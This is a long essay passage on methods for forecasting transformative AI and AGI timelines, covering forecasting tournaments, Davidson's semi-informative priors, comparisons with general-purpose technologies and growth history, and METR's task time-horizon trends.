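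Tetlock next helped run the Good Judgment Project, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. Thousands of volunteers forecast world events, usually less than a year ahead. The researchers randomly assigned them to get either about an hour of training in probability or none, and to work either in teams or alone. Training improved Brier scores by roughly 6–11%, and teams beat people working alone.

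The other findings are correlations. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters were more intelligent, more open-minded and more knowledgeable about politics, and spent longer deliberating and updating their forecasts, though intelligence was not the dominant factor. The project's top scorers, whom it called superforecasters, largely kept their lead in later years, but they have since underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks.

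The project also combined forecasts by averaging them and then pushing the average away from 50%. This can help when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose three people start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that justifies 70%. Someone with all three pieces of evidence should be at about 93%. But if all three reached 70% by reading the same article, the combined forecast should stay at 70%. People who forecast AI mostly read the same charts and one another's posts, so their average should be pushed much less.

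### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

Older long-range forecasts are hard to learn from. In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a study for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), Luke Muehlhauser looked for a track record and found that most past forecasting exercises were too vague to score, were hard to check, or gave no probabilities.

Tetlock had a small set of forecasts without these faults. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change. By 2022 all the outcomes were known. Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasts with the actual rate of change over the period, a demanding baseline that nobody could have known in advance.

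On nuclear weapons, specialists beat the baseline and were more accurate than non-specialists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. On borders, both groups beat the baseline, but expertise gave no advantage (0.097 for specialists and 0.092 for non-specialists), and accuracy fell faster with the length of the forecast than it did on nuclear weapons.

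So forecasting 25 years ahead is not always futile. But the result is fragile, because the specialists' lead depends heavily on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries whose nuclear status changed. Tetlock and colleagues also say that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and that the period was placid.

Their questions about nuclear war are more instructive for AI. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in those ten years, the specialists would have scored worse over the 10- and 25-year questions, with 0.85 against the others' 0.73 (lower is better). People who expect nothing dramatic look skilled until something dramatic happens, so a good record from quiet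 years is weak evidence of who is right about a sudden break, which is what many forecasts of transformative AI are about.

### When to trust intuition

Over their careers, Daniel Kahneman had documented errors of judgment and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses with excellent intuitions. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

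Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, and at first couldn't explain how. When researchers asked about particular cases, the nurses described cues that weren't yet in the medical literature. So a judgment can be good even when the person making it can't explain it. But people can't rely on confidence to tell whether an intuition is sound, because a mistaken intuition feels just like a skilled one.

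Kahneman and Klein, citing Tetlock's study of experts, called long-term political forecasting impossible because they thought it fell so far short of the first condition. Their claim was too strong, since the study had no results beyond five years, and the nuclear forecasts later gave some evidence against the claim.

For AI, the regularity condition holds in part. Scaling laws and benchmark trends offer cues about next year's systems, but no one knows whether any cue available now indicates when AI will transform the economy. The feedback condition does not hold at all for that question. Skill at short-range forecasts can even make forecasters overconfident about the long term, as Kahneman and Klein describe happening to financial and intelligence analysts.

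### What carries over to transformative AI

Formulas have conditions too. Kahneman and Klein list five, and one of them, that the formula be worth its cost, is easy to meet here. The other four cause trouble:

- The forecaster must be confident that the list of variables is adequate. Modellers disagree about whether computing power, time horizons or the supply of research ideas should drive the result.
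- The outcome must be measurable. Researchers' median dates for two nearly identical definitions of full automation were 69 years apart.
- There must be a body of similar cases. Burgess had 3,000 parolees, while forecasters of AGI can only argue about analogies.
- Conditions must be unlikely to change and make the formula obsolete. If AI starts doing AI research, the old relationship between money spent and progress made could break down, and that possibility is central to the forecast.

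The formulas that beat Meehl's clinicians had passed a test on known outcomes. An explicit model of AGI dates hasn't, so its author can't cite the formulas' record as support for it. Someone with strong intuitions about AGI can't cite the nurses' record either, so the experiments don't show whether to trust the model or the intuitions.

Some of the methods carry over to forecasting transformative AI, and averaging forecasts is the safest because part of its benefit can be proved mathematically, without past cases. The average forecast never gets a worse Brier score than the forecasters get on average. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance and another gives it 60%. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16 (lower is better), for a mean of 0.40, while their average forecast of 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, their mean score is 0.20 and the average forecast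 scores 0.16. In the 25-year forecasts, simple averaging slightly outperformed a more sophisticated method. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the forecasters share.

The Hodgkin's study suggests asking AI experts to estimate the parts of a question they can observe, such as how much time AI saves on a given task, as well as give an overall verdict. But in that study, survival data showed how to combine the parts. AI forecasters still have to combine them by judgment, so splitting a question mainly helps to locate disagreements, as it did with Carlsmith's six steps.

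Forecasters can easily check their estimates for consistency by splitting a long period into years. If an event has chance f each year and the years are independent, its chance over T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving each year should therefore give it about a 40% chance within ten years and 72% within 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that people usually raised their estimates too little for longer periods. A forecaster who expects the yearly chance to rise has a good reason to depart from the formula, and can write down by how much.

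Keeping score is also useful in AI forecasting, as long as the questions resolve soon and the scorer includes a simple baseline such as "the trend continues". Tetlock's experts looked much less impressive once he added one. A forecaster who can't beat that baseline on next year's AI results has shown no special skill at judging current progress, and has little basis for asking others to prefer their date for AGI.

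## Base rates and the choice of comparison

Forecasters have no earlier AGI projects to count, so they borrow cases from elsewhere. In reference-class forecasting, they choose past cases that resemble the new one (the reference class), work out how often the event happened in them (the base rate), and then adjust for whatever is special about the new case. Suppose a builder schedules six weeks for a family's new kitchen, but eight of ten neighbours who had similar work done waited more than three months. The family should plan for a long wait, even if the schedule looks convincing. Psychologists call reasoning from the neighbours' kitchens the outside view and reasoning from the schedule the inside view.

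Transformative AI has no obvious comparison, unlike a kitchen renovation, which can be compared with the neighbours' renovations. A forecaster who compares AI with electricity will get a very different date from one who compares it with the invention of farming.

### A base rate for inventing AGI

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) is the most careful attempt to derive a probability from such comparisons. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Since then they have learned only how many researchers and how much computing power went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI. He asked what probability they should give to AGI by the end of 2036, defining AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

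In the simplest version, each year of research is an attempt with a constant but unknown chance of success. Suppose a sensible person would have given the first year a 1/300 chance. The forecaster then starts as if they had already seen one success in 300 attempts. Each failed year adds an attempt but no success, so their estimate for the next year falls to 1/301, then 1/302, and after m failed years to 1/(300 + m).

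Now write N for 1/p. After m failures, the chance that the next year fails too is (N + m − 1)/(N + m), and the chance that the year after it also fails is (N + m)/(N + m + 1). When the forecaster multiplies n of these fractions, each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of n more failures is therefore (N + m − 1)/(N + m + n − 1), and subtracting it from 1 gives the rule:

Chance of success within n more years = n / (m + n + 1/p − 1)

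The years from 1956 to 2020 count as 64 failures, and 2036 is 16 years later. With p = 1/300, the chance of success by 2036 is 16/(64 + 16 + 299), or about 4%. The table shows how much this depends on p. Its middle column gives the chance that someone using the same p would have assigned in 1956 to success within 16 years.

| First-year chance, p | Within 16 years, as seen in 1956 | By 2036, after 64 failed years |
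|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5% | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The top row is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for cases where we know nothing except the record of successes and failures. We know more than that about AGI. Hardly any ambitious research project succeeds in its first year, yet Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long an attempt lasts. It is 91% if each attempt lasts a year, 99% if each lasts a month, and 83% if each lasts two years. Davidson avoids this problem by choosing p to match a chance over a long period, such as 10% within twenty years. Shorter attempts then get a smaller p, so the forecast stays the same.

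Someone who thought AGI would be easy has to lower their estimate drastically after 64 years of failure, but someone who started at 1/300 hardly has to change theirs, because they expected a long run of failures. So "they've been trying since the 1950s" is a good reply to an optimist but doesn't justify a very low forecast. Anyone who gets 1% or 2% from this rule must have expected from the start that AGI would probably take many centuries.

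### Choosing p, and what counts as an attempt

Davidson took p from four comparisons.

| Comparison | What it suggests for p | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
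| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The conjectures have the best data, because AI Impacts had recorded how long mathematicians took to settle them, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. Davidson based the comparison he trusted most on 11 achievements with a median completion time of 75 years. The list includes only successes, so it overstates how often such projects succeed, and he used his judgment to correct for that. The figure for transformative technologies assumes that there have been two in history. He called all four arguments weak and combined them without a formula. His range was 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300, and he thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

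The forecaster must also decide what counts as an attempt. A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total years worked by AI researchers as one attempt. Judging by published papers, AI research was growing by about 11% a year, while American research in general had grown by 4.3%. The faster growth means more attempts in the period up to 2036, which raises his central estimate from 4% to 8%.

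Counting each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system as one attempt raises the estimate to 15%. Some of that rise comes from giving half the weight to versions that ignore the early decades, when computers were too weak for failure to be much evidence. The rest depends on how much companies will spend. Davidson averaged a cautious case, in which the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $100 million, and an aggressive one, in which it costs $100 billion. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so the cautious case was out of date within about two years.

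For his overall estimate, Davidson gave 30% weight to each way of counting attempts and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, then adjusted the weights for the failures so far. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With inputs he considered extreme but defensible, the chance by 2036 ranged from 1% to 18%. He also calculated that his central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

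A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of Davidson's model, called the model "useless" because AGI has no clear-cut first attempt that anyone could assign a sensible probability to. Davidson used the attempts to express uncertainty about how much effort AGI needs, without claiming that they were real events, and he checked whether a more realistic picture would change the result. If AGI requires two separate achievements instead of one, the 4.2% for calendar years becomes 5.4%, and with a hundred achievements it becomes 6.9%. The figure rises because he held the chance of AGI within the first hundred years fixed. Requiring many achievements makes early success almost impossible, so more of the probability falls in later years.

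Another reader, commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the same reasoning should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and a cure for ageing. This is a fair challenge. If ten such projects each had an 8% chance of success by 2036, we should expect about one to succeed, which is believable, but the method would be hard to believe if it predicted a dozen successes. Davidson included the comparison with other technologies under development in 2020 partly to guard against predicting too many. He also suggested a better test, which he hadn't run: apply the method to the inventions that people in 1920 expected to matter, and see how well it would have done.

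The larger limitation is deliberate. Davidson's isolated forecaster has never heard of ChatGPT and would give the same answer whether today's systems were nearly AGI or could barely add. Davidson meant the result as a starting point, which people would then revise in the light of what AI can do. In 2021 he thought that this evidence should lower the chances for the next few years, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the 4.6% is probably too low as a forecast made today, but nothing in his framework says by how much. (His 2023 model of AI takeoff works differently, by estimating how much computing power AGI would need.)

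### Technologies that took decades to matter

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" is about effects on society, so it doesn't give a date for AGI. In slides based on the essay and with the same title, Narayanan divides the process by which a technology changes society into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, early users learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws adapt.

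Each stage has its own delays, and Narayanan considers the last stage the slowest. In a conversation that O'Reilly published, he gave the example of steam-powered factories, which had one big central engine. Owners who replaced it with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came once they put small motors on individual machines and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which also meant retraining staff and managers.

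The comparison implies that AI will transform the economy over decades. *AI 2027* asks what 2027 will look like, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it will look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They expect this even if AI's abilities keep improving rapidly, because the delays come from outside the technology. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the drawbacks are well known. The quality of a new model is therefore not evidence for or against their view, which has to be tested by how people use AI.

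They report that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. They also dismiss ChatGPT's early rush to 100 million users as showing only that many people will try a free app that everyone is talking about, and add that a year later the number had apparently only doubled. That last point is now out of date, since OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. But they are still right in their main distinction, that having access to AI, or opening it once a week, is far from reorganising a business around it.

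The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion with even less attention to the technology. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* ("GPT" here means general-purpose technology), he counts four periods since 1900 in which enthusiasm for automation rose along with the stock market. Three ended in crashes, around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the present one to end soon. Hanson joined the AI boom of the 1980s and says he was gullible. This time, he says, he isn't following the technical details and doesn't need to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks likewise says that a technology needs decades, "essentially a human lifetime", to reshape the world economy.

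Three finished booms are a small sample, and none involved a technology that could help install itself. Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, starts from the same history but adjusts for this difference. He estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He halves that figure because AI has so far spread faster than the PC did by almost every measure, including the growth of company revenue. He gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it will take less than three years, because a sufficiently able AI could act as a firm's IT department and train its staff. His main reason for expecting a longer gap is regulation. The halving is rough, but readers can assess it separately from the base rate and dispute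 either.

The comparison with electricity also assumes that AI improves through a back-and-forth between research and real-world use. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view, which it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor, with *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories before electricity did much for them, but an AI company that uses its own systems for research can change its methods without waiting for hospitals or air traffic controllers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improving AI's technical design would not remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, repeatedly making itself better at AI research. Their comparison is therefore a much stronger guide to when AI will change most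 workplaces than to when it will change AI research.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, objects to the step from "the effects arrive gradually" to "AI belongs with past technologies", because a technology can spread slowly at first and still eventually have unprecedented effects. Narayanan's interviewer at Persuasion (2026) made a related point, that something on the scale of electricity hardly seems normal. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree about the scale, and the main dispute is about speed. They say in the guide that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title.

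### Jumps in economic growth

Growth over thousands of years supports a much more dramatic forecast, and Hanson also made one version of it. In a 2000 paper, he fitted growth curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years and found three phases, which he called hunting, farming and industry. In each phase the world economy grew by a factor of a few hundred in total, and it grew about a hundred times faster than in the phase before. If the pattern continues, a new phase might begin within the next century, with an economy that doubles in days.

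Hanson said that the pattern only "weakly" suggests this. He was right to be cautious, because three phases provide just two transitions and economists have to infer prehistoric output mostly from guesses about population. The pattern also doesn't show that AI would cause the next jump. AI is a plausible candidate because it could supply labour much faster than people can have and raise children, but that argument rests on how AI works rather than on a base rate.

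In 2020 David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a single curve to world output since 10,000 BC. In his model, a larger economy tends to grow faster, partly because more people have more ideas. This produces superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If one doubling takes 40 years, the next 20, the next 10 and so on, the total never exceeds 80 years, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Roodman's median estimate of that date was 2047.

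No economy can be infinite, and Roodman didn't present 2047 as a prediction. He took the result as a sign that very fast growth is less outlandish than the last century suggests. The main evidence against applying the curve is that growth over the last half-century has been slower than the longer history would imply. One likely reason is that people in rich countries began to have fewer children, so more output no longer meant more people to think of new ideas. AI could restore the link between output and new ideas if companies can turn extra money into extra artificial researchers, but data on past growth don't show whether AI can do research, so they won't persuade someone who already doubts it.

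The long history answers the objection that technology cannot advance at the speeds some forecasters describe. Alexander points out that people discovered more technology between 2025 and 2026 than in the century after 4100 BC. The speed has already increased by several orders of magnitude, so a further increase is possible, but the history doesn't show when it might come.

Hanson's two comparisons don't contradict each other, because several slow decades could precede a sudden new phase. But read alone, his essay on general-purpose technologies suggests a familiar sort of boom and bust, while the growth paper raises the possibility that the economy could soon start doubling every month.

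### Predictions that failed

People have also long been wrong about when AI would arrive. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. Over a third of the 95 predictions Armstrong and Sotala examined put AI between 15 and 25 years away, regardless of the decade in which they were made.

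People who use this record of failed predictions as a reference class conclude that the latest predictions of AGI within a few years will also fail. The record justifies giving little weight to an unsupported statement that AGI is twenty years away, but it is weak evidence that AGI is much further off. If experts had said "twenty years" every year since 1956, every prediction that has come due would have been wrong, whether AGI arrives in 2030 or in 2130. A forecaster who discounts the predictions should return to what they would have believed without them, not adopt the opposite view.

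Executives' recent forecasts are a more specific comparison class, though few have been scored properly. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Newport wrote about how that expectation failed in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, and said he would stop reacting to predictions "propped up by vibes". Narayanan's interviewer at Persuasion recalled someone in Silicon Valley pointing at a green field in 2017 and promising that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. Executives have a financial interest in predicting early dates, which the academics of the 1960s mostly lacked. But executives also know more than outsiders about their unreleased systems. Their record is therefore a reason to ask for the evidence behind their dates.

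The subject of the failed predictions also matters. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an essay forecasting the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about the effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo has accepted this criticism. One essay is weak evidence, but it suggests that forecasters should put predictions about what AI will be able to do and predictions about how it will change society in separate reference classes.

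### The argument over "outside view"

Most people in these disputes would say they are taking the outside view. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complained that the phrase had come to cover almost anything. He listed what people meant by it, based on his memories of hundreds of conversations. Besides reference classes, the list included extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd of experts, correcting for one's own bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both this list and his list for "inside view". His impression was that only about 20% of uses of the phrase involved a reference class.

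Kokotajlo objected to the broad use of "outside view" because reference-class forecasting had earned a good reputation in research on forecasting, and people were using that reputation to support methods that hadn't earned it. Someone who says "on the outside view, AGI by 2030 is unlikely" may have a dataset, or may just find the idea weird. Kokotajlo had also met the argument that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen AGI arrive. He thought the lack of past cases was a reason not to rely on it, since counting past cases works best when there are many. He recommended dropping the phrases "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method instead, for example "I'm deferring to the markets" or "this is a wild guess".

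A later reviewer objected to tabooing the phrase "outside view", since people also misuse the word "truth" and nobody proposes to abolish it. In this reviewer's experience, announcing that the phrase was taboo tended to make conversations worse. The reviewer preferred asking people what they mean by it, which Kokotajlo called very sensible, although he stood by his stronger proposal. Another reader defended the two categories as a rough division between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms, as long as nobody assumes that patterns are more scientific, but agreed that calling Hanson's growth phases an "outside view" had overstated the strength of the argument.

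The milder rule seems good enough, and it sorts the arguments above fairly well. Davidson used reference classes, although the data were thin. Hanson's growth phases and his four booms are analogies in Kokotajlo's sense, comparisons with few cases and looser similarities. Alexander uses "outside view" differently. He keeps some probability on AGI after 2045 partly to "leave space for the Outside View argument", meaning that some smart people, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, think AGI could arrive that late. This deference may be wise, but it adds no new evidence about AI, and he would have to change his forecast if Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds.

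### Choosing among the comparisons

Even with clearer language, people can still choose the comparison that suits them. Someone who expects slow change can call AI a technology and compare it to electricity, while someone who expects rapid change can call it a new kind of intelligent being and compare it to the arrival of humans. Both descriptions are partly right. Counting more cases cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about which cases to count.

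Davidson's remedy was to use several comparisons, weight them by relevance, and then update the weights using the record, so that nobody has to decide by argument which comparisons were bad. Suppose that in 1956 a forecaster gave equal weight to a comparison suggesting p = 1/10 and another suggesting p = 1/100. The chance of 64 failures in a row is 12% on the first and 61% on the second. The weights should therefore shift from 50:50 to about 17:83, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 13% to 10%.

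Past evidence can help a forecaster choose between comparisons only when they imply different things about years that have already passed. The comparisons with electricity and with Hanson's growth phases are both compatible with ordinary economic growth up to now, so that growth gives little reason to prefer either. The forecaster has to weight them by judgment, and the weights can affect the forecast more than anything else. For example, if one comparison gives a 2% chance of a transformed economy by 2035 and another gives 60%, a forecaster who puts 70% of the weight on the first gets 19%, and one who puts 30% on it gets 43%. Kokotajlo warned against treating such intuitive weighting as the lesson of the forecasting tournaments, and he said that Tetlock didn't recommend it.

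Narayanan and Kapoor object to compromise for a different reason. They say that their view and *AI 2027* rest on incompatible accounts of how technology affects society, so a mixture of the two may make no sense, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong. This is a good reason not to write a scenario halfway between the two, but it doesn't justify giving either one 100%. A forecaster can put 70% on one account and 30% on the other without believing in a blend of them.

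It would help if forecasters named their comparison before working out what it implies, and said what would make them abandon it. Narayanan and Kapoor have partly done this by saying that self-improving AI would make them more likely to be wrong. They are also planning an early-warning system for when AI agents become able to transform particular kinds of work.

Forecasters may also have reason not to use a reference class at all. Davidson says that his method isn't much use when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as they could with the number of transistors on a chip. A forecaster who believes that time horizons or some other metric can measure the remaining distance to AGI should rely on that metric more than on the comparison with electricity or Laplace's rule. There is more reason to stay close to the base rate if the forecaster doubts that any such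 metric exists.

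## Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast from such a metric is to assume that it will keep growing at its past rate and calculate when it will reach the level that matters. The metric has to cover both today's systems and much stronger ones, and most AI benchmarks have too narrow a range. In early 2025 the best systems correctly answered about 5% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts from over 100 fields. By October they correctly answered about 25%, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025). On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the best score rose from about 75% to 85% in less than a year.

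A score of 85% can't keep rising by ten points a year for long. Once the best systems get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer separates good systems from better ones. Researchers then write a harder test. When Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced one such test in *GDPx*, the best model scored 12%. But that score can't be used to extend a trend that reached 85% on an older test. Second Thoughts gives an earlier example in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Someone who studied speech recognition scores in 2013 could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

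### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measured the difficulty of each task by how long it takes a skilled person. By early 2026 its suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For example, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and one payment-processing program takes almost 24 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an estimate. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. From these results METR fits a curve that gives the system's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

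Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours, and a β of about 0.58 roughly reproduces the published results. The curve then gives an 81% chance of success on a one-hour task, 69% on a three-hour task and 31% on a 48-hour task. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or a little over an hour.

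METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, not by how long an AI can work by itself. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR wants tasks that are hard to split up, such as debugging a system in which every repair reveals a new fault.

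The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draw a straight line through the points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

| Model | Released or announced | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min |
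| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5.3–66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 h | not reliable |

The first four rows are from January, when METR (2026) released the enlarged suite. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' horizons less. The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are therefore probably a little too high to compare with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

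### From twelve hours to a working month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025) reported that AI might manage month-long tasks by 2030, at a time when METR had measured one doubling every seven months. The same calculation now gives earlier dates. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings. METR's January release gives three doubling times, for trend lines starting with models from 2019, 2023 or 2024. The dates in the third column come from multiplying each doubling time by 3.8 and counting from 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The last two columns repeat the calculation from other starting points.

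| Line starts in | Doubling time | 50% success, from 12 h | 50% success, private tasks only, from 7 h 11 min | 80% success, from about 1 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | July 2028 | January 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2027 | September 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | March 2027 | November 2027 |

Changing only the starting year moves the date by 13 months in the third column. The fourth column leaves out the roughly 15% of tasks that METR has made public. METR (2026) found in March that leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mainly because the model did extremely well on a few public tasks about AI research. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. If so, a few tasks can move the forecast by several months.

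The last column assumes that the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon. The dates in the table range from January 2027 to January 2030, even though they all come from one model's results on one set of tasks.

It also ignores the interval around the 12 hours, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, AI would reach the milestone in July 2026 if the trend starts from 66 hours, and in November 2027 if it starts from 5.3 hours. July 2026 has already passed, but METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours at the time, so nobody could have used it to check whether an AI had reached the milestone.

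### Time as a measure of difficulty

*The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, argues that the vertical axis of METR's chart makes no sense because the time a task takes people depends on too many things to measure how hard it is. Counting the words in a passage takes longer if the passage is long or the alphabet is unfamiliar. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for years. Marcus and Davis thought GPT-4 could have a horizon of 30 seconds on one reasonable set of tasks and 20 minutes on another.

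A time horizon is only meaningful for a particular set of tasks. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though the models themselves hadn't changed. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different horizons, so the growth rate seems to carry over between fields better than the horizon itself.

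Researchers can check whether longer tasks are harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty does rise that way for most task lengths, but it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Marcus and Davis's objection is strongest for this range, which the best models crossed mostly in 2024.

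Witkin complained in *Against the METR graph* that METR based its human times on a very small and unrepresentative group of people. METR says these times are probably longer than an expert who already knows the project would need, because its contractors start with no background. If every time were ten times too long, each horizon would be too, and the forecast date for month-long tasks would be about 14 months later (3.3 doublings at 131 days each). The slope would stay the same unless the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones, and METR has measured few long tasks.

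### Reliability and messy work

Few companies would let an AI work unsupervised if it failed half the time. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so a stricter standard mostly delays the forecast date. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

A 50% success rate is also more useful than it sounds. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A company that learns which tasks are in the reliable third can give those to the model. Failures on other tasks matter less when they are easy to find and fix, as in programming, where people can run tests and undo changes, than when they are irreversible, as in a cargo ship collision.

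METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Second Thoughts reports that METR rated many of them for messiness on a 16-point scale, with an average of 3.2 and no task above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Mistakes rarely carry a penalty in METR's tasks, and none of the tasks require working with anyone else. METR's original study found that AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them. This is some evidence that the trend's slope holds for messier work, but the study included nothing as messy as a research paper.

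Company data now allow a rough comparison between benchmarks and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark estimates were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because experts work faster on projects they know. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would lag benchmarks by about five doublings, or 22 months at 131 days per doubling. Naam argues that the gap is widening.

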